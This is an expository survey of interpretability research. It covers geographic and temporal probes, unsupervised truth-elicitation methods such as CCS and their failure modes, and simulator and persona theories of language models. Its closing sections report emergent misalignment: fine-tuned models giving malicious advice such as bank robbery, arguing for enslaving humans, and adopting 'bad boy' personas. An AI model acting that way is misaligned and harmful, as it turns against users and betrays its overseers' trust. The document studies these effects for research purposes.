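Take January, April, July and October. Suppose each month appears near another mention of itself twice as often as chance predicts, near a month three months away exactly as often as chance, and near the opposite month half as often. The formula turns these ratios of 2, 1 and ½ into scores of 2/3, 0 and −2/3. Vectors with two dimensions can match all of them:

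- January (0.82, 0)
- April (0, 0.82)
- July (−0.82, 0)
- October (0, −0.82)

The dot product of January's vector with itself is 0.82², or about 2/3. Its dot product with April's vector is 0, and with July's it is about −2/3. The months lie on a circle in calendar order, although the calculation used only how often the words appear together.

The same applies to cities. Lisbon, Madrid and Barcelona lie roughly in a line from west to east, with about 500 km between neighbours. Suppose the score is 1 for a city with itself, 0.5 for neighbours, and 0.25 for Lisbon with Barcelona. If we subtract the average of the three vectors from each, then along the direction in which they differ most, Lisbon is at −0.61, Madrid at 0 and Barcelona at 0.61, so a linear probe can read longitude from it. A second, weaker direction separates Madrid from the other two and bends the line into an arc.

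For their general result, Karkada and colleagues assume that the association between two months or two places depends only on the distance between them. They prove that the vectors then vary as waves along the calendar or across the map. If associations fade exponentially with distance, the slowest waves are the strongest. Months repeat in a cycle, so their slowest sine and cosine together trace a circle. A series of historical years forms a curved line because it has a beginning and an end, and places form a curved sheet because they vary in two dimensions.

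A weighted sum of a few slow waves can approximate latitude or longitude, and each faster wave adds detail. For a map, the bound on the probe's squared error is proportional to 1/√r, where r is the number of directions the probe uses, so using four times as many directions halves the bound.

The researchers found these shapes both in word vectors computed from English Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters. The line of years had kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the wars that the association between two years no longer depends only on the gap between them. For the 48 contiguous US states, a formula based only on distance gave roughly the same main patterns as the word vectors and the language model.

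The researchers removed the information about how often months appear together by setting every association between two months to zero, then recomputed the vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The order came from other words. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

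In their explanation, the time of year t is a latent variable that affects many words at once:

P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − t_i)]

Here t_i is the time of year when word i is most common, and g is a bump-shaped function that makes the word more likely near that time and less likely far from it. Averaged over the year, the association between two words depends only on how far apart their peaks are. Because thousands of words share this pattern, removing the few associations between months barely changes it.

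### Is a map made of associations still a map?

The theory weakens the case that a successful probe reveals a world model. Word co-occurrence counts alone produce circles, timelines and map-like sheets, so finding one of these in a language model does not show that the model has learned more than word associations.

In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) built a time axis from the difference between the vectors of early and late texts, using collections that included the State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019. They found that positions along such axes recover meaningful chronological order, and took this as a further sign of "grounded representations". But speeches from 1990 and 2015 also use different vocabulary, which could produce the same order.

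The theory also weakens the opposite conclusion, that such a probe has found only patterns in text. "Ski" and "December" appear together because there is snow in December where most of the writers live, and the names of neighbouring towns appear together because people travel and trade between them. If a probe can predict latitude from a vector with an R² of 0.79, it carries information about latitude, however the vector was computed. Location is a latent variable behind many words, and compressing their counts recovers part of it, so the contrast between world and text is to that extent a matter of degree.

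Word statistics partly reflect the distances between places, but text also links places for other reasons. Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors are most similar to the names of places in the east or the west. Eastern names were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and western names to American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue". A probe that relies on spelling would tend to put Manila too far west, since Filipinos mostly write American English. A representation of location would not make that mistake. Barenholtz recommends tests of this kind, on places or dates that differ from what their names and the surrounding words suggest.

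### Order within countries

A map should put Naples south of Milan, and knowing that both are in Italy is not enough to do that. R² barely measures this kind of accuracy. Countries are small compared with the globe, so the score depends mainly on finding the right country. Barenholtz calculated the R² of a predictor that receives each place's true country and always guesses the average position of that country's places. It reached 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2's scores.

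To isolate geographic order within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates and correlated what remained. For latitude, the correlation was 0.36 for Llama-2-7B, 0.25 for the article vectors and 0.07 for GloVe. For longitude, the correlations were 0.24, 0.11 and 0.05, respectively. Replacing each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for the place's country removed all order within countries, yet raised R² from 0.88 to about 0.93.

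Another of Barenholtz's results suggests that these correlations understate what Llama-2 encodes. The original probe had to place whole countries, and errors in placing them dominated its fit. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear formula could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to the remainder, and the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what the static vectors could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. Much of what Llama-2 encodes about the order of places within countries is therefore missing from the static vectors, or at least isn't linearly available there.

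Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places in the United States support the same conclusion. With only one country to fit, the probes reached an R² of 0.80 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.86 for the largest. Modell (2026) found in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* that Llama-2-7B's activations separate many states linearly, so states might play the same role here that countries play on the world map. For places in New York City, R² was only 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.36 for the largest, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to most of the places being obscure.

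Newer models are also much better at identifying countries than cities when they answer in words. *GPSBench* (2026) tests whether models can name the place at given coordinates. GPT-5.1 named the right country 81.1% of the time and the right city 12.9% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.5% and 23.0%. There are far more cities than countries, so accuracy would drop even for a model with a fairly good map. Small random shifts in the coordinates changed accuracy little, which suggests that the models were not just recalling strings of digits.

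### Regions left out of training

Barenholtz also left whole continents out of the probe's training data, and its predictions were then worse than guessing the average for every representation. For latitude and longitude respectively, R² was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2-7B, −0.03 and −0.68 for the article vectors, and −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe. With the Americas left out, the median longitude error for Llama-2 was 152 degrees, almost halfway around the globe.

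This is weaker evidence against a map than it looks, because without the Americas hardly any places in the data lie far west of Greenwich, and the probe has almost no examples of how the model encodes western longitudes. The model could have a good map in its own coordinates that the probe cannot convert into degrees. That would fit Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that the probe puts left-out countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. When Barenholtz left out blocks of years instead, Llama-2 kept an R² of 0.19, while GloVe fell to −0.11 and the article vectors to −0.27, which is a small advantage for the language model.

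All these tests hide a region from the probe, but the language model was trained on text about it. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes a stricter design, which trains models on geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities and then tests them on 100 invented cities in an "Atlantis" absent from the pretraining data. Each city's name is a random number, so the name contains no clue to its position.

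*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) withheld parts of two real cities from training and asked models to describe places there. Models given coordinates as text recalled places from their training well, but those given location as a continuous quantity described places in the withheld areas better. Written digits don't indicate which places are close together. Separate tokens for neighbouring positions caused a similar problem in the planetary-orbit model that Liu and colleagues examined.

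### Whether models use the coordinates

Several researchers have edited models' representations of places and dates to see whether the output changes to match. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity tracks release dates. Fixing its value changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book.

Modell extended this to individual years. He fitted a curve for the years 1950 to 2020 through Llama-2-7B's activations. Then, for 1,400 titles, he added the curve's point for a chosen year to the activations. This made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of the chosen year. The effect was strongest at layers 8 and 14, was gone by layer 20, and varied considerably with the chosen year.

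In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) changed the activations for Tokyo in GPT-Neo, a small open model, until a probe read them as the location of Buenos Aires. A classifier that predicts the country from the model's last layer then scored Argentina and Brazil higher and Japan and China lower, but not by enough to change its answer. The researchers also edited the activations for cities before the model completed sentences about which country each city is in. Making the encoded locations more accurate raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while making them less accurate reduced it almost to zero. That collapse could reflect general damage to the activations, so the Tokyo edit, which shifted the scores in a predictable direction, is better evidence.

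These edits show that the models use what the probes found, but word associations alone could produce the same results. If the direction towards Buenos Aires encodes vocabulary associated with South America, adding it will favour Argentina whether or not the model represents coordinates. An edit would be more informative if its predicted effect depended on geometry. One could move a town 500 km east in the activations and check whether the model's stated distances and directions to many other towns, including towns that texts never mention alongside it, change by the right amounts.

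*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a simpler experiment of this kind on scenes of objects. The researchers changed the encoded position of an object, asked the model in which direction it lay, and concluded from the answers that the model uses the encoded positions. The usual associations between names could often supply the answer for real towns, but not for these objects, because their arrangement depends on the scene.

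## Whether truth probes find facts or a character's opinion

What people write about Tokyo's location is nearly always correct, so a model can treat it as fact and rarely be wrong. On many other questions people write things that are false, and a model has to track what each writer believes to predict their text. A probe that seems to detect truth in a model's activations might therefore be detecting somebody's belief, or wording that tends to accompany true statements.

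### Searching for truth without labels

Researchers can train a probe to find truth in a model's activations using statements that people have labelled true or false, but the labels will contain people's mistakes and don't exist for questions that people can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the logical fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false.

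CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The researcher runs the model on both texts and records its activations φ at the last token of each.

The most obvious difference between the two is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". CCS removes this difference by normalisation, which subtracts the average of each group:

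φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation over all texts ending in "Yes", and μ⁻ is the average over all texts ending in "No". The hope is that the remaining difference within a pair mostly reflects which answer is right.

A linear probe then converts each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

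The function σ squeezes any number into that range. Training chooses the weights θ and the constant b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gives 0.5 to every text would also make this loss zero, so CCS adds a confidence loss, which is small only if one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency loss is then 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both has a total loss of 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives a probability of 0.85 for "Yes".

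The losses don't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, which ranged from film reviews to common-sense questions. The models' own answer probabilities, adjusted so that each answer was chosen half the time, gave 67.2% accuracy, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

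The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They took this as a sign that CCS can recover a model's knowledge even when its output is wrong. But they also found that correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the drop may only be due to the unusual prompt.

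A simpler method did almost as well, reaching 70.1% without using either loss. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most (their first principal component), and answers according to which side of zero each difference falls on along that direction. So most of the success seems to come from the contrast pairs, and very little from the logical consistency that motivated CCS.

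### Why the losses cannot single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Let h(q) be 1 for the questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest, and consider a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Substituting these into the losses gives

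L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

L_confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The second line holds because h is either 0 or 1, so one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The averaged answer is (h + h)/2 = h, so the probe's answer to every question matches the feature.

For example, let h be 1 if the question has an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" and "Is Paris in Spain?" both have 14, so the probe outputs "Yes" with full confidence for both. The loss is zero each time, even though the second answer is wrong.

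A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing p with 1 − p for both texts of each pair flips the probe's answers to those questions without changing the loss. In the earlier example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss is still 0.01. The proof needs a small repair to the confidence loss, which as first stated favours probabilities near 0 over those near 1. The repaired loss is the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.01 before and after the flip.

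So the losses don't identify truth, just as the evening posts from Leeds didn't identify the weather, and more questions would not help. But the theorems prove only that the rival probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. To answer by letter count, a linear probe would need a direction in the activations along which "Yes" lies above "No" for questions with an even number of letters and below it for the rest. Few language models are likely to have such a direction, though many may have one that separates right answers from wrong ones. Burns and colleagues could not have reached 71% otherwise.

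Which feature CCS finds in practice depends on which features the activations encode in this form and how much of the variation between activations each one accounts for. Both have to be measured by experiment, because no theorem determines them.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues added competing features to the questions and checked which feature the label-free methods found. Their main results are for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They trained 50 CCS probes in each setting, each from different random starting weights.

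In the first experiment, the question was whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). The principal-component method and a clustering method instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy, and many CCS probes did so perfectly.

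The outcome depended on the data and the model. When the task was to choose a text's topic, the correct choice was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the random word, and the simpler methods still found it. Probes were also less likely to learn the random word on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, although some CCS probes still did.

Real data rarely contain the word "banana" inserted at random, but they often contain opinions, so the second experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Each review was followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and then by a question about what the reader thinks. All the label-free methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. For T5-FLAN-XXL, the effect was clear only when Alice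 repeated her opinion several times.

Probes trained with labels still worked well in these experiments, so the activations still encoded the right answer, but the label-free methods found something else. It is less certain that this was a representation of Alice's belief. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a label-free probe may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt.

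The third experiment removed that shortcut, because Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question. The prompt contained three examples of Alice choosing the topic of a text, and a statement that she always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer on these texts, although they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. The simpler methods mostly predicted the correct topic, and T5-FLAN-XXL showed no effect.

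This result is more ambiguous than it looks because the prompt's last line has the form "Alice says 'Choice 2'". If Alice would say that, the line is a true statement about her, so a probe that predicts her answer could be tracking the truth of the sentence the model has just read. A cleaner test would need a model designed so that a character's answers differ from the truth, such as one trained to make mistakes whenever "Bob" appears in the prompt. Even so, a researcher cannot tell from the unlabelled data which half of the probes to trust.

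Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a better set of logical requirements could exclude Alice's beliefs. A person's beliefs are roughly consistent too, so a model's representation of them would pass most of the tests that the model's own knowledge passes. A researcher could list all the features that behave like this and pick out the right one if there were only a few. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the list would be very long, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet.

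### Features more prominent than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran similar tests on a wider range of methods and more realistic data. Besides CCS and its simpler relatives, they tested prompts that use the model's earlier guesses as examples. They also trained a probe with labels on an easy task (which of two numbers is larger) and applied it to harder ones. For most tests they used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and no post-training.

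The first dataset pairs a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. When the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2.

The researchers suggest that a professor's agreement is more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense, but they inferred this from the drops in accuracy that it is supposed to explain. The largest drop could also have happened because the professor's answer, which is normally good evidence, changed the model's own estimate of which solution was right.

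That explanation does not work for the second dataset, a set of political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement has one label for whether it is factually correct and another for whether it leans left or right, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the question in the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. When it was about factual correctness, nearly every method's answers still matched the leaning labels better. The only exceptions combined many principal-component probes.

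The same happened with comments on news sites. Even when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all but one method gave answers that matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the explicitness labels. The method that combined principal-component probes had avoided political leaning, but it did not avoid toxicity.

Another test concerned questions without a factual answer. The researchers mixed the mathematics solutions with political value claims, for instance that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method should give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and value claims scores in between. For this test they used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and measured relative confidence as

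C = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the scores of the mathematics solutions and P for those of the political claims, with averages μ_G and μ_P. C approaches 1 if all the political claims score close to the mathematical average, and it is 0.5 if both sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time, but C stayed below 0.6 for every method that had no labels for the task. If the two averages are equal, a C below 0.6 means the political scores had at least two thirds of the variance of the mathematical ones.

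A large gap between the averages also lowers C, and CCS failed this way by separating mathematics from politics. The method that reuses the model's own guesses failed differently. Canavan and colleagues report that it ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct, which treats one group's values as facts. The model had no post-training, so this leaning came from its training text or from the repeated guessing, which could amplify a small initial tendency.

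Researchers can try to remove the prominent feature first. Normalisation already does this for the "Yes" and "No" endings, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. It proposes sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems with the professor's answer, and accuracy barely improved.

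Normalisation can also remove the difference between true and false texts. If every solution in the training data is correct, every text that calls a solution correct is true, so subtracting that group's average removes whatever the true texts have in common. As expected, CCS did much worse on such data. The same argument applies when every solution is incorrect, but CCS did no worse there, which the researchers call surprising.

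Newer label-free methods also depend on what is prominent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for logically consistent labels that the model can predict from each other. The researchers tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked only which of two poems was better. Without labels, nothing indicated whose taste to apply, and the method did no better than random guessing.

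### Truth directions that carry over to new topics

Probes trained with labels give better evidence that models encode something close to truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Llama-2 models with simple statements that nobody disputes, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Their simplest probe uses the difference between two averages as its direction:

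θ = μ_true − μ_false

A probe like this could be detecting probable text instead of truth, because true statements about cities are usually more probable than false ones. Negation reverses this pattern. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes only to separate likely from unlikely text. On datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, these probes did worse than chance at identifying true statements.

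The truth probes transferred much better. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were more than 95% accurate on translations such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'." Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have almost nothing in common except that some of the statements are true.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of this success the wording alone could explain by training classifiers on short sequences of letters and words from the statements, without a language model. Within the two number datasets, these classifiers scored 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe's high score there is little evidence about the model. But when trained on number comparisons and tested on translations, the classifiers scored 0.49 and the probes 0.97. When trained on statements about cities and the negations of those statements,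 then tested on negated translations, the classifiers scored 0.50 and the probes 0.96 to 0.99.

This doesn't exclude every influence of wording, because a language model also learns which words are associated, as static word vectors do. A probe could detect the close association between "carne" and "meat", for example. The negated translations are good evidence against this explanation, because there the statement with the associated words is false.

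Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use these directions. They asked the models to label Spanish translations as true or false, and added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of each false statement. If D is the average probability of the label "true" minus that of "false", the size of the effect is

effect = (D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

An effect of 0 means that the edit changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence as actual true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction found from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on false statements, and the reverse edit had an effect of 0.97 on true ones. Directions found by ordinary logistic regression classified these statements about equally well but had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. Probes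 with similar accuracy can therefore find directions that differ greatly in how much they affect the model's output.

The result is less convincing because the direction that separates likely from unlikely text also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, even though it is a poor guide to truth. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 for these translations, so editing either could change the model's label. The truth direction's larger effect suggests that it contains more than plausibility, but testing negated statements would better separate truth from plausibility.

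The true statements are also commonly believed, because nobody disputes them, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their probes don't distinguish between the two. Testing the probes on a new topic doesn't help if truth and common belief agree there as well. The experiments show that the probes detect more than wording, but not whether they detect the state of the world or what most authors would accept.

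### Readings that change with layer, task and conversation

If a model had a single direction for truth, a probe that is accurate on one kind of statement at a given layer should also be accurate on other kinds at that layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of four models in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In a Llama model with 32 layers, the probes trained on simple statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 on. But between layers 4 and 10, they ranked almost every false negated statement above every true one. From the middle layers on, they worked for both kinds of statement.

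The probes from the early layers had mostly learned a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not". At layer 7, this direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that works regardless of negation. The two directions accounted for equal shares at layer 12, and the second accounted for more in the middle layers. A layer 7 probe would have seemed excellent to a researcher who tested it only on statements without "not".

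For arithmetic and for counting how many of five cities are in Germany, truth also became readable only in later layers, and probes transferred worse as the number of steps grew. This is what one would expect if the model first has to compute the answer.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found a similar dependence on the material in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. For 45 pairs of well-known facts, a single direction ranked a true statement above a false one 93.8% of the time, compared with 98.9% for a full probe. For a mixture of obscure facts and common misconceptions, the figures were 63.8% for the single direction and 84.1% for the full probe. A direction fitted to plain statements scored 98.1% on new plain statements and 7.9% on negated ones.

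Vicidomini's method finds the direction along which true and false versions of a sentence differ most, much like the simple alternative to CCS. When Vicidomini mixed plain and negated sentences, the direction it found was almost exactly the one for negation and had little in common with the general direction for truth. Negation, an ordinary feature of English rather than an added distractor like "banana", was more prominent than truth.

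Instructions also affect what probes find. Farquhar and colleagues tested label-free methods on Chinchilla with questions that invite common misconceptions. The methods did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally and avoid myths, although the instruction doesn't change which answers are true. Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model to judge correctness changes the direction of its truth probes and can make them transfer better between factual tasks. One explanation is that a model doesn't always evaluate whether the text it reads is true, since predicting the next word of a false sentence may not require computing that it is false. Burns and colleagues had listed such evaluation as a condition for CCS to work.

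A probe's reading can also change over the course of a conversation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a short factual question was correct, then kept the probe fixed for the rest of the conversation. When the user only asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, 81 wrong answers stayed wrong. These answers came from 80 distinct questions, and the probe's reading rose on 79 of them, as if the answers had become more likely to be correct. The model wasn't playing a character, so role-play can't explain the rise.

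The probe's reading also rose when an answer changed from wrong to correct and fell when it changed from correct to wrong, as it would if the probe measured truth. Only the errors that the model kept contradict that interpretation, and Tran concludes that the reading correlates with how firmly the model keeps an answer. The result held for new questions on Qwen2.5-7B and had some support from Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold for new questions on the four other models. Tran didn't edit the activations, so we don't know whether the probe's direction influences which answers the model keeps.

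## How models infer and simulate the speaker

Simulator theory extends the idea that language models need to track writers' beliefs into a general account of what these models do. Authors differ in their beliefs, aims and style, so knowing what kind of author wrote a text helps to predict how it continues. A base model that predicts well will therefore infer what kind of author wrote the text so far and continue it as that author would.

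Hardly anyone disputes that text has many authors, and the example of the cricketer and the gardener in Leeds showed how knowing the writer improves prediction. We still need evidence that models infer the writer, because a real model might predict imperfectly or predict well in some other way. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the generated text much as a writer's state of mind influences their writing.

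To test the second claim, Andreas steered the network he had trained on his artificial encyclopedia. When he set its starting state to the average over articles by one kind of author, it wrote as that kind of author 89% of the time. He also cites a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. The activation of one neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was high or low, and fixing its value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

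In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested how closely current models match the mixture of people who wrote their training text. If a model has learned how people reply in conversation, it should predict people's replies about as well as its own. This was nearly true of the base models they tested. Post-trained versions of the same models predicted their own replies very well and people's replies much less well. The result shows that base models fit the mixture better, but not that they do so by inferring who is speaking.

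### A simulator without a character of its own

The essay *Simulators* (janus, 2022) gave the theory its name. It distinguishes the simulator, the trained network, from the simulacra, the characters and scenes in the text it generates. The laws of physics govern a student who fails an exam, but the failure reflects the student's limited knowledge, not a flaw in those laws. Similarly, a wrong answer in generated text may reflect the limits of the character who gives it rather than those of the network.

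According to the "prediction orthogonality thesis" in the essay *Simulators*, a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the model's own. Karvonen's chess model fits this description. When games began with random moves, it continued them as a weak player would, although it could find better moves. *Simulators* also acknowledges that several rules could predict the training text equally well but make different predictions on new text.

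Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing many possible characters at once, with each new sentence ruling some of them out. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person chooses an object at the start, but a chatbot can play without choosing one, by giving answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply several times, it will sometimes name different objects that all fit the answers, which a player who had settled on one object would not do.

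The same reasoning applies to false statements. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish a model that makes things up, a model that plays an honest character with outdated information, and a model that plays a liar. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might say France are the champions, as a well-informed person would have said in 2018. Regenerating the answer should produce many different claims if the model is making things up and the same claim if its information is outdated. A model playing a liar might also repeat one claim, but it would have to tell different lies to listeners who know different things, so asking the question in several contexts could expose the deception.

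On this view, it makes little sense to ask what the network itself believes. Andreas argues that a model trained on authors who contradict each other has no beliefs as a whole, and that only the individual authors it models have beliefs. Shanahan and colleagues similarly deny that a base model has an authentic voice behind its roles. But they take no position on whether a network explicitly represents its characters, whereas Andreas claims that it does to some extent. Shanahan and colleagues also confine their argument to base models and say it is unclear whether it holds after further training.

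### The Assistant as a selected persona

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the theory to AI assistants. They propose that a model learns to simulate many personas during pre-training, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Users interact mostly with this character. Marks and colleagues turn the idea into predictions about how training changes an assistant and collect the evidence for and against it, but they don't present the idea itself as new.

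A post-trained model can still predict documents when nothing indicates that the Assistant is speaking. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued with computer code, as if the request were a line in a programming notebook.

The persona selection model implies that characters in the original training text should affect the later assistant. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* by adding a character to that text. They define a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, which makes it a latent variable of the text. They had another model write short first-person comments based on a list of values, and inserted these comments into about 10% of the training documents. They then trained 3-billion-parameter models on this text and gave them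 all the same post-training.

Models trained on the comments throughout pretraining followed the listed values best and made safer choices in moral dilemmas unlike any in the training data. Adding the same comments only near the end of pretraining did not lead to safer choices in the dilemmas. The benefits shrank when the post-training examples did not match the planted character. These results fit the persona selection model, although the advantage of early exposure might have causes unrelated to characters.

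### Insecure code as evidence about the speaker

The persona selection model predicts that training a model to give a particular reply to a request will make the Assistant more like a character who would reply that way. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model malicious in general.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions and argued for enslaving humans. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank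 and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Car maintenance has no obvious connection with bank robbery, but a person who deliberately gives bad advice about one is more likely to recommend the other. An example with invented numbers shows how fast such evidence can build up. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is careful and 1% that it is malicious. A careful assistant leaves a security hole in 1% of its programs and a malicious one in 90%. After one insecure program, Bayes' rule gives the odds

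P(malicious) / P(careful) = (0.01 / 0.99) × (0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 0.91

One insecure program raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 48%, and a second raises it to about 99%. But if the user asked for insecure code, and careful and malicious assistants would both comply 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.90 = 1 and the probability of malice stays at 1%.

Real models behave this way. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on the same insecure code don't become broadly malicious if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. This technique, called inoculation prompting, leaves the replies unchanged, so the insecure code alone can't be what makes a model malicious. But the result doesn't prove that the model reasons about characters. A model that already complies with requests for insecure code has little to learn from the reworded examples, so training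 on them may change it less.

Another of their examples is harder to explain without a speaker. Models trained to use archaic bird names also give the number of US states as 38, as it was in the late nineteenth century. The bird names are harmless, and their most obvious link to the 38 states is the period in which a speaker lived.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model gets only a score for each answer, not bad answers to imitate. They suggest that this training easily produces general malice because the model already has a representation of it. Some of these models described themselves in their written reasoning as playing a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT".

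The view that training only updates probabilities is nevertheless too simple. Marks and colleagues conclude that it is somewhat too strong for the evidence. Post-training also creates some internal features that the base model lacks, although in one study they made up less than 1% of the total.

### Persona features inside models

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the internal change behind emergent misalignment. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, then compared how active each of its 2.1 million features was before and after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice. They chose 1,000 of the features whose activity rose and added each one's direction to the original model's activations.

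Ten features strongly controlled malicious behaviour. The researchers named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed malice in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

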